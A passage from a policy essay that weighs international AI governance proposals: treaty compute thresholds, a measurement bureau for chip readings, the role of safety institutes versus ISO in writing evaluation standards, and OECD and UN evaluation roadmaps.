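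Other proposals set different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews one by Bilge that would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would hand training over to a joint body at 10²⁴, the level at which MIRI's draft imposes its ban. These differences suggest that negotiators could not simply ask experts for the right threshold.

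One commenter on MIRI's post predicted resistance because the treaty's limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and suspected that governments had chosen theirs for political reasons. MIRI's researchers replied that they had concentrated on safety and hoped the analysis would be useful to regulators. The rules also differ by more than this comparison suggests, because the EU and California attach duties to models above their thresholds, whereas the treaty would ban them.

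A more serious problem is that training a model of a given strength takes less and less compute. If efficiency has tripled every year since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, a developer could have trained an equally strong model with 10²⁴ FLOP by about April 2026. Scher and colleagues expected this and would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would eventually require governments to monitor home computers. Their compute limits therefore stay effective only if the research ban works, and research is harder to measure than compute.

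The secrecy condition would also be hard to meet. Before a monitored run, a developer would have to disclose all its training code and data to the treaty's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors would check the code for banned techniques. Staff would work under supervision, the developer would log their access, and inspectors could not remove storage devices. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information as a risk. A successful research ban would make some of these secrets less valuable, but companies would have to hand over the code before they knew whether the ban was working.

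The draft does let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would then lapse unless the governing council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. If a new algorithm cut compute needs tenfold, a lower limit could take effect that day and lapse a month later because one of the two countries objected.

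Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent for a numerical limit. But that limit suited the weapons programmes, whereas a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop the leading AI companies from training new frontier models. The draft's other examples fit better, since the 1922 naval treaty required governments to scrap warships and the 1991 strategic arms treaty required them to retire warheads.

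Scher and colleagues concede that neither leading power wants such an agreement yet, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. They reject waiting until AI looks more dangerous, because nobody can predict when a training run will produce a dangerous model, and once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as training. This is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that 10²⁴ is the right number. The counting rule would be useful even without the ban, and governments could test it in ordinary reporting.

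### A measurement bureau for computing

A much less demanding idea is a shared measurement body for AI computing, modelled on the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Publicly funded computing centres would run known jobs and publish readings from their chips, such as power use, temperature and clock speed. Researchers could use these records to develop ways to tell whether a chip is training a model, running an existing one or doing something unrelated to AI.

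Switzerland would be a plausible place to start. Its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and researchers have used it to train Apertus, a model whose parameters and training data are public. A public project can label its runs openly, while a private developer may want to keep that information from rivals.

This would meet the condition that specialists work together before diplomats do, and it would not need the leading powers at first. It could also supply something like a reference, a labelled run that anyone could use to check a counting or detection tool. The body would have to keep adding runs, because new chips and training methods would make the old ones less representative.

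The comparison with the metre fails when a participant wants to cheat. Members of the Metre Convention had little reason to falsify a length, but a company facing a compute limit could alter the software that reports its chips' readings. Readings from sensors outside the chip would be harder to falsify, though some sensors could reveal details of the model's design. The centres that volunteered would also be the ones that worried other countries least. This would matter less if governments used the body to develop methods and did not treat membership as proof of compliance.

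### Should safety institutes write the tests?

Government institutes have technical staff and access to models, so researchers have often proposed that they write evaluation standards. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at an Oxford workshop saw the institutes as evaluators, developers of standards and coordinators of outside testers. Roberts and Ziosi later proposed that ISO and similar bodies write general standards for well-understood problems, while institutes and industry groups write the detailed specifications that change quickly.

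They considered letting newer organisations replace ISO, as happened with internet standards. They argue that internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect, whereas AI companies can sell their products without common safety tests. ISO's established links with regulators and certification could give companies a reason to use such tests. They also considered ISO's fast-track procedures, but concluded that these would still be too slow and could give companies more influence with less scrutiny.

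The second concern also applies to ISO's normal procedure. Interviewees said that some large technology companies place experts on several national committees, which gives the companies influence in a system where each country has one vote. Civil society groups could rarely afford to take part as fully. A company may be able to influence how the standard defines the test, even if it cannot change its test score.

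Roberts and Ziosi studied standards for fairness in language models, which may be unusually hard to agree on. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to use a standard based on an American rule of thumb, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's as a sign of discrimination. Countries probably disagree less about whether an agent has broken into a computer, so capability tests should be somewhat easier to standardise.

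The evidence also only partly supports the assumption that institutes are faster than ISO. The Network took 20 months from its founding to produce its first guide, which is within the 18 to 36 months that ISO allows. Its members did other work during that time and needed only about seven months after their San Diego meeting to finish the guide, but it is less specific than the standards they would have to write under this proposal.

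Fort suggests using different groups of countries for different standards. Like-minded countries could agree on safety thresholds, where speed and shared values matter. The United States and China might start with incident response plans, and a broad group like ISO's could handle standards that need wide participation. This is a sensible way to get around missing powers, but a threshold agreed only by like-minded countries would leave their competition with China unresolved.

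### Two roadmaps for common evaluations

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, recommends that governments and companies:

- balance common tests with local needs;
- test AI systems throughout their use, not only before release;
- train qualified examiners and protect companies' confidential information;
- adapt tests to different kinds of companies and uses;
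- involve many groups in developing the tests while building on existing work.

The roadmap argues that standardised evaluations would cut costs and make it easier for new companies to enter the market, but gives no estimate. The savings depend on tests that vary little between regions, yet two of the roadmap's five steps call for adapting tests locally. AI evaluators could agree on a common core of tests, as the OECD did for chemicals, and let each country add its own.

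The roadmap suggests learning from financial auditing how to handle secrecy, which could help with confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Auditing practice would not settle whether a company may remove the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion, and the roadmap does not propose who should decide.

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a more concrete plan from New York University, proposes that the UN's AI dialogue produce a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework with common risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. Regulators would develop the framework with the UN's scientific panel, and a separate mechanism would provide templates for mutual recognition.

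The UN's main advantage is that the United States and China are both members, as are the 118 countries that Camelli and de Mooij count as excluded from existing international AI initiatives. Camelli and de Mooij respond to worries about sovereignty by arguing that countries can make their rules compatible without making them identical. They also expect resistance from groups such as the G7, which might see the UN as a competitor, and respond that the UN would connect existing work and leave technical standards to bodies such as ISO.

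The timetable is harder to defend. It allows six months to set the scope, a year for technical discussions and six months to turn the results into a negotiated text. If the process started when the paper was published in January 2026, it would end in January 2028, eight months after the last scheduled dialogue. The dialogue was designed for discussion rather than negotiation, and it received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Governments would have to give it a new mandate before it could produce the agreement Camelli and de Mooij propose.

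They also expect the scientific panel to supply evaluation protocols and advice on safety thresholds. The panel has since decided not to recommend policies. It could still compare protocols and report how much their results differ, but governments would have to choose the thresholds.

Templates for mutual recognition could be ready long before countries have reason to trust one another's evaluations. The UN plan would be stronger if it required institutes to test the same models independently before governments used the templates, much as national measurement laboratories compare their results first.
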